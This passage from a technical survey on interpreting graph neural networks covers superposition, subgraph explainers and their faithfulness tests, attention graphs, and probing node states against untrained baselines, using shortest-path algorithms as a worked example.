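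The order of the numbers within a state is also arbitrary, because reordering them along with the weights that read or write them leaves the outputs unchanged. A state of 32 numbers has 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) possible orderings, in addition to the rescaled versions described in the previous section.

Weights are easier to read when few of them matter. The two-layer shortest-path network that He and colleagues trained with a sparsity penalty has 18,240 connections between units. Ranking them by weight size was enough to find the ten that carry out Bellman-Ford. But in a network trained on several tasks, a weight's size is the same whichever task the network is performing, so it can't show which connections serve which task.

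### What one state can hold

Aggregation discards information. If a node's two neighbours send the values 1 and 3, the sum is 4 and the mean is 2, the same as if both send 2. The maximum and minimum differ between the two cases. A network that sums can still distinguish the two cases if its message function squares the values first, which gives sums of 10 and 8. To interpret a 10 in the node's state, a researcher then has to guess that the network squared the values.

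The amount of merged information grows quickly with the number of rounds. In a tree where every node has three neighbours, the first round brings in 3 nodes, the second 6 more and the third another 12. After ten rounds, a node's state can depend on 3,070 nodes, including itself. If the state has 32 numbers, that is about 96 nodes per number. Researchers call this bottleneck over-squashing. A distant node's value may be missing from a state because the learned algorithm doesn't use it, or because the state is too small to hold it. Bellman-Ford avoids this problem because each node only needs to store the shortest distance found so far.

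Oversmoothing shrinks the differences between node states. Suppose three nodes in a row hold 0, 6 and 12, and each node repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. The values become 3, 6 and 9, then 4.5, 6 and 7.5, and the gap between the ends halves every round. After ten rounds it is about 0.01. The three values would look equal on a plot, but a later function could still multiply the gap by a thousand and use it. States that stop changing may also look like a finished algorithm, even when repeated averaging is the only cause. Minimum aggregation doesn't average values, so the distances in Bellman-Ford stay distinct however long it runs.

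### Several features in the same numbers

A network can also use the same set of numbers to represent several properties. Researchers call these properties features, and a network usually represents each one as a direction in the space of possible states. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer of *n* dimensions representing many more than *n* features.

Three features fit into two units if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

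$$A = (1,\ 0), \quad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the state by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only *A* is present, the state is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for *A* and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which correctly leaves only *A*. If *A* and *B* are both present, their readings are 0.5 each and the reading for *C* is −1, so the ReLU correctly leaves *A* and *B*. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the state is (0, 0), the same as if none were, so the arrangement suits features that rarely occur together. The first unit responds to all three features, so a researcher who looks at it alone cannot give it one meaning.

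Pertl and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of superposition in graph networks. They built tasks whose relevant properties were known in advance. In one task, every graph was a chain of 20 nodes, and most nodes had one of 16 types. The network had to report each type that occurred on two adjacent nodes. The researchers varied the width of the last layer and trained each version from 16 random starting points. To find the direction of a property such as "has type 5" or "is next to type 5", they trained a linear probe, a small model that predicts the property from the node state. They measured how strongly these directions overlapped.

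As the layer became wider, the overlap fell, rose at around 16 dimensions, and then fell again. The researchers suggest that near that point the network uses its extra room to form new features before it spreads out existing ones. In wide layers, the directions for whole graphs came close to the best possible spacing. The directions in the node states, which are what matter for following an algorithm through its rounds, often overlapped about as much as random directions or more.

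In the second task, each graph contained rings of three to six nodes, connected by short paths, and each node's only input was its number of neighbours. One label was on if the graph had both a triangle and a hexagon, the other if it had both a square and a pentagon. The networks had three layers of 16 units, four times as many units as there were ring lengths, so lack of room could not explain any overlap in how they represented those lengths. Pertl and colleagues trained each design 250 times and compared the directions for being inside a ring of each length. The table gives the share of cases in which at least two of the four directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value. Pooling is the operation that combines all node states into one vector for the graph.

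| Design | Pooling | Node states | Graph vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (normalised sum) | mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GIN (plain sum, then a small network) | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |
| GAT (sum with learned weights) | mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |

The pairs were most often triangle with square and pentagon with hexagon. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to the short walks that start and end at the same node, which detectors for nearby ring lengths have to share. Many of the networks were still highly accurate because the pooling and the readout separated the ring lengths that the node states had mixed. A researcher who found a direction that picks out triangles in such a network might not notice that it also picks out squares.

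Pertl and colleagues use "superposition" for any sharing of directions. Their results therefore cover more than superposition in the strict sense, since four features in 16 dimensions don't have to share directions. They also counted a property as present if its probe ranked a positive node above a negative one at least 60% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so some of the overlapping directions may belong to properties the network barely represents.

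The feature names may also be inaccurate, since message passing cannot in general detect a triangle. In these graphs, each ring meets the rest of the graph at a single node, so a triangle appears in message passing as a run of two adjacent nodes that have two neighbours each, with a better-connected node at either end. A square appears as a run of three such nodes. The direction labelled "inside a triangle" may therefore represent a short run of these nodes, which would also explain why triangles and squares look alike.

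### Methods that mark an important subgraph

Most work on explaining graph networks avoids the states altogether and asks which part of the input a prediction depends on. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the first general method of this kind. It takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and searches for a small subgraph $G_S$ that maximises

$$H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S).$$

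Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction *Y* is. The first term is constant because the network is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that makes the prediction least uncertain. Testing every subgraph is impractical because even twenty edges have more than a million subsets, so the method multiplies each edge by a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the original prediction likely, while penalties push them towards 0 or 1 and keep their total small. The method then drops the edges with low numbers. It selects node features in the same way, using a second set of numbers.

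Ying and colleagues tested the method on synthetic graphs in which planted patterns determined the labels. It found the patterns with up to 43.0% higher accuracy than the alternatives they tried. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists several successors. PGExplainer trains one model that produces explanations for all inputs, CF-GNNExplainer searches for the fewest edge removals that change the prediction, and GraphLIME fits a simple linear model to the surroundings of a node.

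Suppose such a method works perfectly, and a researcher uses it to explain why a network that computes shortest paths outputs a distance of 6 for node *c* of the four-node graph. It marks the edges *s–b*, *b–a* and *a–c*. The distance is still 6 with only these three edges, and removing any of them changes it. This explanation is correct, but it would be the same if the network ran Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm, or a procedure that lists every route and picks the shortest. It leaves out *s–a* because the final answer doesn't depend on that edge. But the temporary 7 at *c*, which distinguishes Bellman-Ford from Dijkstra's algorithm, comes from *s–a*.

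The method's soft edges, which scale messages, can also produce wrong distances in a network with minimum aggregation. Halving the message from *a* to *c* turns a candidate distance of 6 into 3, and multiplying it by zero creates a path of length 0, which the minimum then selects. Removing an edge from such a network requires deleting the message instead of scaling it.

### How reliable the marked subgraphs are

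Researchers usually test an explainer by planting a pattern in the training graphs and checking whether the explainer finds it. This assumes that the network uses the whole pattern. A common pattern is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but that the square or the triangle alone does too. An explainer that marked only the triangle might describe the network correctly and still get a lower score.

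*GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a method that generates graphs the network treats as typical of a class. For some classes, these graphs did not match the intended shape. For a network trained to recognise wheels, the study predicted that it would mistake any graph with several triangles around a common node for a wheel. The study then tested such predictions on specially built graphs, and for one class derived from the house shape, the network misclassified a large portion of them. The generated patterns helped in forming hypotheses, but the evidence came from testing the network on these deliberately misleading graphs.

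Other tests cut out the marked subgraph and run the network on it alone. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) points out that picking the highest-scoring edges often leaves disconnected fragments, and a network trained on connected graphs may do badly on them for that reason alone. A poor score could therefore mean that the explainer chose the wrong edges or that the input was too unlike the training graphs.

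Researchers call an explanation faithful if it contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction. They measure sufficiency by changing the rest of the graph and checking that the prediction holds, and necessity by changing the explanation and checking that the prediction changes. An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction has a faithfulness of zero. For example, one edge is enough to establish that a graph has edges, but deleting that edge from a graph with other edges doesn't change the prediction. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that different measures of faithfulness also disagree, so an explanation may do well on one and badly on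 another.

Some networks have a built-in explainer, in which one part selects a subgraph as the explanation and a second part makes the prediction from that subgraph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, proved that even then the explanation may not be the real basis for the answer. In their example, the network must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant. The first part can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The second part predicts the answer from the selected node's colour. The network is always right, but its explanation is a single green or violet node, because the counting happens in the part that was only supposed to select the subgraph.

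They then trained networks to do this on purpose. The prescribed explanation was background pixels for images of digits turned into graphs, and punctuation for sentences. In eleven of twelve combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched the prescribed ones with an F1 score (a measure of agreement) of at least 92%. The networks were mostly about as accurate as normally trained ones, and sometimes more accurate. Azzolin and colleagues also report that such explanations can emerge without manipulation.

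Standard faithfulness tests often failed to reject these explanations. One test, which replaces the unmarked part of a graph with that of another graph, rejected 99% of them on the digit images but at most 3% on the red and blue graphs. A new test that applies many kinds of changes to the unmarked part rejected almost all of them on the images, but only about half on the red and blue graphs.

Even without deception, an edge's score depends on the rest of the graph. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed the marked subgraph back into the same network and compared the two sets of edge scores. In four types of self-explaining network, the scores changed, mainly on edges that had no bearing on the correct answer. They changed because the second pass weakens some edges, which alters the messages and therefore the node states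 from which the network computes its scores. Tai and colleagues improve explanations by lowering the score of every edge whose score shifts on the second pass. The scores of important edges were mostly stable, but they also shifted when a strong penalty forced explanations to be very short, and accuracy then fell from at least 95% to 81%.

Better tests and more stable scores would make it clearer which edges mattered, but they would not distinguish between two algorithms that depend on the same edges.

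### Attention Graphs

Attention seems more promising because it belongs to the computation itself. A graph transformer is a network in which every node can receive a message from every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. It computes how much weight $\alpha_{ij}$ node *i* gives to node *j*, and updates the state by

$$h_i' = F\Big(h_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}.$$

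The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned functions of the two nodes' states, and their dot product is large when they point the same way. Each node's weights add up to 1. The matrix *V* determines the content of the messages, and *F* is a small feedforward network. A layer may contain several of these mechanisms, called heads, side by side, each with its own weights.

*Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) combined all of a network's attention weights into one table. The researchers averaged the heads within each layer, after checking that different heads tended to favour the same pairs of nodes, and then multiplied the tables of successive layers. Suppose the second layer gives node *x* a weight of 0.6 on *y* and 0.4 on *z*, and the first layer gives *y* a weight of 0.5 on *w* and *z* a weight of 0.25 on *w*.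 The combined weight from *x* to *w* is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. In the resulting Attention Graph, the number on each link measures how much attention one node gives another, directly or through intermediate nodes.

Each of the seven datasets was a single network of documents, with a class for every node. Cora and Citeseer contain scientific papers linked by citations, with topics as classes. Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia articles, classed by monthly traffic, and the other three contain university web pages. Most edges in the citation networks join nodes of the same class, but few do in the other networks. El and colleagues compared four designs, using one or two layers and one or two heads. In two of the designs, nodes attended only to their neighbours, with fixed weights in one and learned weights in the other. In the third, every node could attend to every other, with a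 bonus for close ones. The fourth had no restriction or bonus.

Researchers compared attention with the input graph by keeping only the strongest links in each Attention Graph, about as many as the input had edges, and calculating the F1 score between those links and the input edges. The table shows results for the networks with two layers and two heads.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges within a class | F1, with bonus | F1, unrestricted | Accuracy, with bonus | Accuracy, unrestricted |
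|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 81.0% | 37.9% | 0.3% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 73.6% | 39.0% | 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 23.5% | 34.0% | 0.4% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 22.4% | 50.1% | 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Cornell | 183 | 13.1% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Texas | 183 | 10.8% | 47.1% | 3.0% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 19.6% | 41.1% | 1.5% | 0.78 | 0.81 |

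The unrestricted networks hardly reproduced the input graph. This is not very surprising, because their attention formula contains no information about edges.

El and colleagues drew the strongest links as a grid, with a row for each node that gives attention and a column for each node that receives it. The networks with the bonus showed a diagonal line because their nodes attended mostly to themselves, which suggests that these networks classified documents largely by each document's own words. The unrestricted networks showed vertical lines because a few nodes received strong attention from all the others. El and colleagues call these reference nodes and hypothesise that the network classifies each node by comparing it with them. They conclude that the two designs use different algorithms to reach similar accuracy.

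### Whether reference nodes do the work

Accuracy was similar on the three small university datasets, where results varied by several points between runs. But on Chameleon and Squirrel, where the vertical lines were among the clearest, the unrestricted networks scored 13 and 8 points lower. The grids also show little about how much attention each node receives. On Squirrel, they show only the strongest 0.8% or so of about 27 million pairs of nodes, so a column may stand out even if its node receives a small share of all attention.

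The Attention Graph keeps only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ from the update formula. A node with weight 0.9 that sends the value 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a node with weight 0.1 that sends the value 9 contributes 0.9, ten times as much, yet the weights alone would make the first node look dominant. The graph also omits the old state $h_i$, which each node adds to what it receives, and *F*, where any comparison between a node and a reference would probably have to take place. El and colleagues acknowledge that the product of the tables may not capture the non-linear steps between layers, and that merging heads and layers may oversimplify.

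Heavy attention can have almost no effect on the output. In many language models, a large share of attention goes to a meaningless first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, looked for sinks in graph transformers trained on molecules of about 23 atoms. He blocked all attention to the most-attended atom and divided the resulting error by the error after blocking a random atom. In GraphGPS, a network that scores pairs with the same kind of product $q_i \cdot k_j$ as in the formula above, the ratio was 1.01, so the most-attended atom mattered about as much as a random one. In GRIT, which scores pairs differently, the ratio was 2.06.

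He also replaced the scoring formula inside GRIT with the product, and the largest share of heads that concentrated on the same atom rose from 0.09 to 0.68. The swap made the network much less accurate, but the shares still differed, at 0.21 and 0.53, between two networks with equal accuracy and no access to the molecule's structure. The concentration therefore seems to come largely from the scoring formula.

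El and colleagues' unrestricted networks use that formula, so their reference nodes could be sinks that the networks hardly use. Bismuth's evidence comes from ten-layer networks on small molecules and may not carry over to two-layer networks on thousands of documents. To support their interpretation, El and colleagues cite the benefit that graph transformers get from an added node connected to all others. But when Bismuth gave GraphGPS such a node, most attention usually went to an atom instead, and that atom's messages were about a tenth of the average size.

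An attention map also reveals nothing about what the network has learned when the graph is a ring of identical atoms, because every atom must receive the same share of attention whatever the weights. Ying and colleagues objected early on that an edge has the same learned attention weight for every prediction, even though it may matter for one node's label and not for another's. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) found that in language models that take graphs as input, the parts of the graph with the most extreme internal values did not always receive the most attention.

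El and colleagues present the comparison with reference nodes as a hypothesis and report no intervention to test it. One could test it by blocking attention to the reference nodes and to an equal number of random nodes, as Bismuth did with atoms. One could also replace a reference node's words with those of a document from a different class and check whether the predictions for other nodes shift accordingly. The hypothesis doesn't specify which quantity the network compares or how the result leads to a class, so it would need more detail before anyone could match it to the node states.

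## Probing node states for properties and intermediate values

If a candidate algorithm would keep a certain quantity at each node, such as the shortest distance found so far, researchers can test whether the node states contain it. They train a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from the states. A probe can detect the quantity even when it is spread across many units.

### How researchers train and score a probe

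The researcher first trains the network as usual and then freezes it, so that probing cannot change its weights. The next step is to run it on a set of graphs, save the state $h_v$ of every node after every round, and calculate the true value $z_v$ of the quantity separately. For each round, the researcher then fits a linear probe with weights *a* and a constant *b* by minimising the squared error

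$$\sum_v \big(z_v - a \cdot h_v - b\big)^2.$$

For a yes-or-no property, a logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For a property of a whole graph, the probe usually receives the pooled vector instead of a single node's state.

The score must come from graphs that the probe has not seen. It's safer to hold out whole graphs than single nodes, because neighbouring nodes share much of their information. For numerical properties, the usual score is

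$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_v (z_v - \hat z_v)^2}{\sum_v (z_v - \bar z)^2},$$

where $\hat z_v$ is the prediction and $\bar z$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For yes-or-no properties, researchers report accuracy or AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

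Fitting a separate probe to the input and to each layer gives a series of scores. A rise from one layer to the next means that the property has become easier to read with a weighted sum. The network hasn't gained information about the graph, since everything in its states comes from the input.

### What probes have found layer by layer

In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) probed six networks trained to predict an electronic property of molecules. Two were message-passing networks, GCN and GIN, and four were graph transformers. They trained the probes on 100,000 molecules and tested them on 20,000 others. For ten chemical substructures, such as benzene rings, the average AUC was 92.5% for GCN, 79.9% for GIN and between 96.5% and 99.6% for the transformers. Summing the input features of all atoms, without a network, gave 84.4%, partly because those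 features already include whether an atom is in a ring.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues examined two networks layer by layer, GCN and the transformer GraphGPS. In both, probing scores rose sharply from the input to the first layer, held steady in the middle layers and declined towards the end. The researchers suggest that the last layers specialise in the training task and discard information irrelevant to it.

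Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, looked for properties from graph theory. One of their datasets, ClinTox, contains 1,491 drug compounds labelled as toxic or not. Their best network on this dataset, a GIN with five message-passing layers, a pooling step and three dense layers, reached an accuracy of 0.93. The table gives *R*² for three properties, with a dash where the probe failed to converge.

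| Stage | Number of nodes | Average path length | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Layer 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Layer 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Layer 4 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Layer 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | – |
| Pooled vector | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Dense layer 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Dense layer 2 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Dense layer 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |

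The sharp change at the pooling step has much to do with the probe's input. Before pooling, the researchers sorted the node states by length, joined them into one long vector and filled the unused places with zeros. The amount of padding reveals the number of nodes, regardless of what the network has computed. After pooling, the probe received only one short vector. The rise for average degree (the average number of neighbours) may have a similar cause, because mean pooling turns the degrees of individual nodes into an average degree.

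Their other main experiment used artificial graphs, each containing a three-by-three grid, a house or both, and the network had to identify the graphs with both. A grid contains four squares and a house contains one, so a network can solve the task by checking whether a graph has five squares. A GIN classified every test graph correctly, and probing for the number of squares gave an *R*² of 0.87 in the pooled vector, 0.93 in the next layer and 0.88 in the one after. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the number of squares.

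But an *R*² of 0.93 is not evidence that the network counts squares, because a network that detects the grid and the house separately can do equally well. A grid contributes 4 squares and a house contributes 1, so a linear probe can compute the total from the two detectors. Even a probe using only the presence of a grid would reach an *R*² of about 0.94 if half the graphs contain both shapes and the rest are evenly split between grid only and house only.

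Distances matter more for shortest-path networks, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning*, built a probe for them. It learns a matrix *B* such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d(i, j),$$

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. To limit the computation, they used only pairs at most three edges apart. The score is 1 divided by the total error, so higher is better. They compared nine methods with a control network that ignores edges altogether. On the Cora citation network, with random node features, GCN scored 11.24 for distance, exactly the same as the control, while GAT scored 12.98 and the best method 24.16.

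A second probe predicted which of two nodes lies on more shortest paths. GCN scored 70.24 and GAT 76.12, against 53.8 for the control. GCN's states thus helped identify the central nodes but were no better than the control's for measuring distances. Zhao and colleagues probed only the final states, so their results can't show in which round this information appeared.

In *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026) used probes to predict each node's class from the input and from every layer of GCN and GAT. They measured the entropy of the probes' predictions on a scale from 0, when a probe is certain, to 1, when it considers all classes equally likely. Across 12 datasets and both designs, a rise in entropy from input to output correlated with a fall in the probe's accuracy (correlation −0.67).

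They also trained networks of eight different depths on artificial graphs. Where most edges joined nodes of the same class, entropy fell after the first layer in all 20 runs with two or four layers, but rose in deeper networks. So the first layer of a ten-layer network may do something different from that of a four-layer network trained on the same graphs. Where few edges joined nodes of the same class, entropy rose after the first layer in all 80 runs. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. For single nodes in these graphs, Bao and colleagues found that it was a poor guide to whether the probe favoured the right class.

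### Matching single units to logical descriptions

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) asked whether individual units have meanings that people can put into words. They began with simple statements about a node and its surroundings, such as "is nitrogen", "is next to two oxygens" or "has a neighbour with exactly three neighbours". They then searched for the combinations of these statements, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best described each unit. At each stage, the search kept the ten best descriptions and extended each by one statement.

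To score a description, let *C* be the nodes for which it is true and *U* the nodes at which the unit's value exceeds a threshold. The score for one graph is

$$\frac{|C \cap U|}{|C \cup U|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{v \in C \cap U} h_v}{\sum_v h_v},$$

where $h_v$ is the unit's value at node *v*. The first factor measures how well the two sets overlap, and the second gives the share of the unit's total activity that the overlap accounts for. Suppose a unit has the values 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 on five atoms, and the threshold is 1.5, so that *U* contains the first three. If a description is true for the first, second and fourth atoms, the overlap is 2 out of 4 and the activity share is 7 out of 10, which gives a score of 0.35. The search averages this over all graphs and uses the threshold that gives the best result.

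In a three-layer GIN that predicted whether molecules cause mutations, one unit responded to carbon rings and at least three responded to NO₂ groups, which are known to cause mutations. In a network that classified films by their casts, many units matched descriptions that mentioned only the number of neighbours, with a perfect score of 1. In the mutation network and a network that classified online discussions, the units that mattered most for predictions typically scored only about 0.5. In ten-layer networks, the average score fell with depth.

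A description can match a unit on every training graph and still be wrong on other graphs, for the same reason that the number of squares seemed to explain the GIN. Xuanyuan and colleagues also found that scores generally fell during training, sometimes with no gain in accuracy. Units were thus easier to describe early in training, which suggests that some matches come from the network's design.

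### What an untrained network already encodes

Message passing can compute useful quantities even with random weights. Suppose every node starts with the value 1, the message is the neighbour's value times a random weight *w*, and the aggregation is a sum. After one round, each node holds *w* times its degree, so on the four-node graph, *s*, *a*, *b* and *c* hold 2*w*, 3*w*, 2*w* and *w*. A linear probe can divide by *w* to recover every node's degree with an *R*² of 1, even though the network is untrained. After a second round, the values are 5, 5, 5 and 3 times *w*², where the multipliers are the numbers of two-step walks from each node. With mean aggregation, all nodes would hold the same value and the probe could not recover their degrees.

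For this reason, a probing study needs an untrained baseline, which is a network of the same design with random weights and its own probes. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues do not report one. Their probes predicted node degree with an *R*² of 0.99 in the first layer they list for ClinTox, but an untrained sum-aggregating network would probably score nearly as well.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues did make the comparison. The table shows the average AUC for the ten substructures and the average *R*² for properties of a molecule's three-dimensional shape, which the networks never received as input. The shape probes for GCN did not converge.

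| Network | Substructures, untrained | Substructures, trained | Shape, untrained | Shape, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.5% | 92.5% | – | – |
| GIN | 89.7% | 79.9% | −0.55 | −139.4 |
| Graphormer | 97.5% | 96.5% | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 98.1% | 97.1% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 96.3% | 99.3% | 0.08 | 0.59 |

For substructures, four of the six networks scored lower after training than before, some only slightly. GRPE's AUC of 99.5% doesn't show what the network learned, because it scored 99.6% with random weights. For shape, however, three of the four transformers improved a great deal, so training seems to have made shape easier to read from their states.

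*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a later study of a graph transformer that builds drug molecules, reached the same conclusion about simple chemical properties. It compared probes on 32,054 molecules, and for every property the probe on the untrained network scored within 0.036 of the probe on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586.

### Control tasks and the power of the probe

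A probe can also succeed because it does some of the computing itself. Suppose the state of node *c* stored the weights of the edges along each route in separate units. A linear probe could add up the weights of one route, but it could not pick the shortest of several. A larger probe with non-linear steps could do both and would output a distance that the network never computed. However, a linear probe will miss a quantity that the network uses but stores in a more complicated form. Zhao and colleagues used a two-layer network as the probe to compare the centrality of nodes, so its success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's would be.

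Control tasks measure how much a probe can do on its own. In the simplest version, the researcher shuffles the correct values among the nodes and retrains the probe. If the probe still fits its training data well, it is powerful enough to memorise. A more demanding version assigns a fixed random number to each type of node, such as "carbon with three neighbours". The probe can learn these numbers on some graphs and apply them to others, although computing them would not have helped the network with its own task. If the probe does about as well on this task as on the real one, the real result is weak evidence that the network computed the property.

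*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) combines several of these checks in networks other than graph networks. It starts with a linear decoder, adds a series of larger ones to see how much more they recover, and compares the results with those for shuffled targets and random encoders.

Simple statistics of the graph make another useful baseline. In the PATTERN benchmark, networks must mark the nodes that belong to a planted pattern. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026) reports that just marking the nodes with the most neighbours is 79.8% accurate, and that a linear model using counts from within two steps of each node reaches 86.6%. A probe for pattern membership could therefore score above 80% on states that contain little more than such counts.

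Theory also shows where probes should fail. If colour refinement gives two graphs the same colours, plain message passing cannot distinguish them, so a probe of its states should not be able to either. If a probe does, it has probably found a shortcut in the test graphs. *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) describes such a test on graphs that represent optimisation problems. Neither linear nor non-linear probes could reliably recover the number of connected parts from the states. When the researchers added information about random walks to the same states, the *R*² rose to 0.51, which showed that the probes were able to find the property.

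Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tried to control for other features of a molecule by comparing each molecule with a copy that had a nitro group removed. Removing the group changed the network's vector in similar directions across molecules, and a linear probe separated the two versions with an AUC of 0.99. Comparing pairs excludes many accidental differences between molecules with and without the group, but removing the group also makes every molecule smaller.

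### Decoding the right value at the right round

Most of these studies probe for fixed properties of the input, such as the presence of a ring or a node's degree. To support the claim that a network runs Bellman-Ford, probes would have to recover the algorithm's intermediate values, each at the round in which the algorithm produces it.

The test case on the four-node graph is node *c*, whose final distance is 6. After the second round, its distance estimate should be 7 under Bellman-Ford and 1000 under Dijkstra's algorithm. A researcher would train the probe for the second round on many other graphs and then apply it to *c*. A prediction near 7 favours Bellman-Ford. A prediction of 6 would have to be a coincidence or a guess from related features, because the state of *c* cannot yet depend on the edge *s–b*.

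A probe's average score can hide the errors that matter for telling algorithms apart. If the probe returned final distances of 0, 3, 1 and 6 instead of the correct 0, 3, 1 and 7, its *R*² would still be 0.97, even though it was wrong at the only node that distinguishes the algorithms. The large number that stands for infinity can inflate the score further. After the first round, the Bellman-Ford values are 0, 4, 1 and 1000. A probe that detected only which nodes the source had reached, and returned 0 for those and 1000 for the rest, would have an *R*² of 0.99998 without decoding any distances. Researchers should therefore score reached nodes separately and report the error on the nodes where the candidate algorithms disagree. They can also train probes for other quantities, such as the final distance or the number of hops, and check which quantity each round's states fit best.

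Even a correct 7 needs an untrained baseline when the network aggregates by minimum. Suppose random initial weights happen to give one unit the update

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \min_u \big(0.5\, h_u^{(t)} + 2\, w_{uv}\big),$$

where each node counts as its own neighbour at distance zero. Starting from 0, 1000, 1000 and 1000, the unit's values are 0, 8, 2 and 500 after one round and 0, 4, 1 and 10 after two. The best straight line through the second set of values turns them into 0.17, 2.92, 0.86 and 7.05, which match the Bellman-Ford values with an *R*² of 0.998. No training has taken place, and the probe still reads about 7 at node *c*.

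More rounds and longer paths would expose this unit, because it halves the contribution of earlier edges each round. A trained network that runs Bellman-Ford must give every edge on a path the same importance. If it reuses one update, a probe fitted to some rounds should also work on the others, since the same update has to read the distance every time. These tests are harder to pass than scoring well at a single layer, and a network with random weights is unlikely to pass them.

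### Present in the states, but perhaps not used

A network may pass all of these tests without using the value the probe found. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues write that if a property can be predicted from a network's states, it is useful for the network's task. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn against this inference and point to language models that encode grammatical properties the models' task doesn't require. Their own untrained networks are a clearer counterexample, because they hadn't been trained for any task but encoded substructures about as well as the trained ones.

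Xuanyuan and colleagues found units that matched a description well but contributed little to the prediction. They also found that deleting a unit was a poor way to measure its importance, because other units often carried much the same information. A probe may read that information from one unit while the network relies on another.

The network may also have computed a value in an unexpected way. In the network that He and colleagues trained on distances and reachability together, a probe for reachability would have scored well on their test graphs. Someone looking for breadth-first search would have taken this as evidence for it, although the network was only converting distances into reachability.

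Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses a value. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes an experiment on language models that reason through a series of internal vectors. The researchers replaced the vector at one step with one from a problem with different links, then let the model continue. In one type of model, whether the answer switched to that of the other problem clearly depended on the step and on how deep in the chain of links the two problems differed. The pattern was less clear in another type. A probe that recovers the value of 7 at node *c* gives researchers a direction in the node's state, and they can try the same experiment along that direction.

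## Tracking node states across iterations

Researchers can save the node states after every iteration and study how they change, for instance which states become more similar and when they stop changing. Unlike probing, this doesn't require researchers to choose a quantity to look for beforehand, which is useful for NeuroSAT because nobody knew in advance which quantities to look for. If the network was trained to follow a known algorithm, researchers can also use the saved states to find the step at which it departs from that algorithm.

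### Bellman-Ford as a path through the states

In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) trained a network on the distances and predecessors that Bellman-Ford holds at every step. Each node state had 128 numbers. They removed all ReLU units, leaving maximum aggregation as the only non-linear operation. That is enough for Bellman-Ford, because the network can find the smallest of several distances by negating them, taking the maximum and negating the result.

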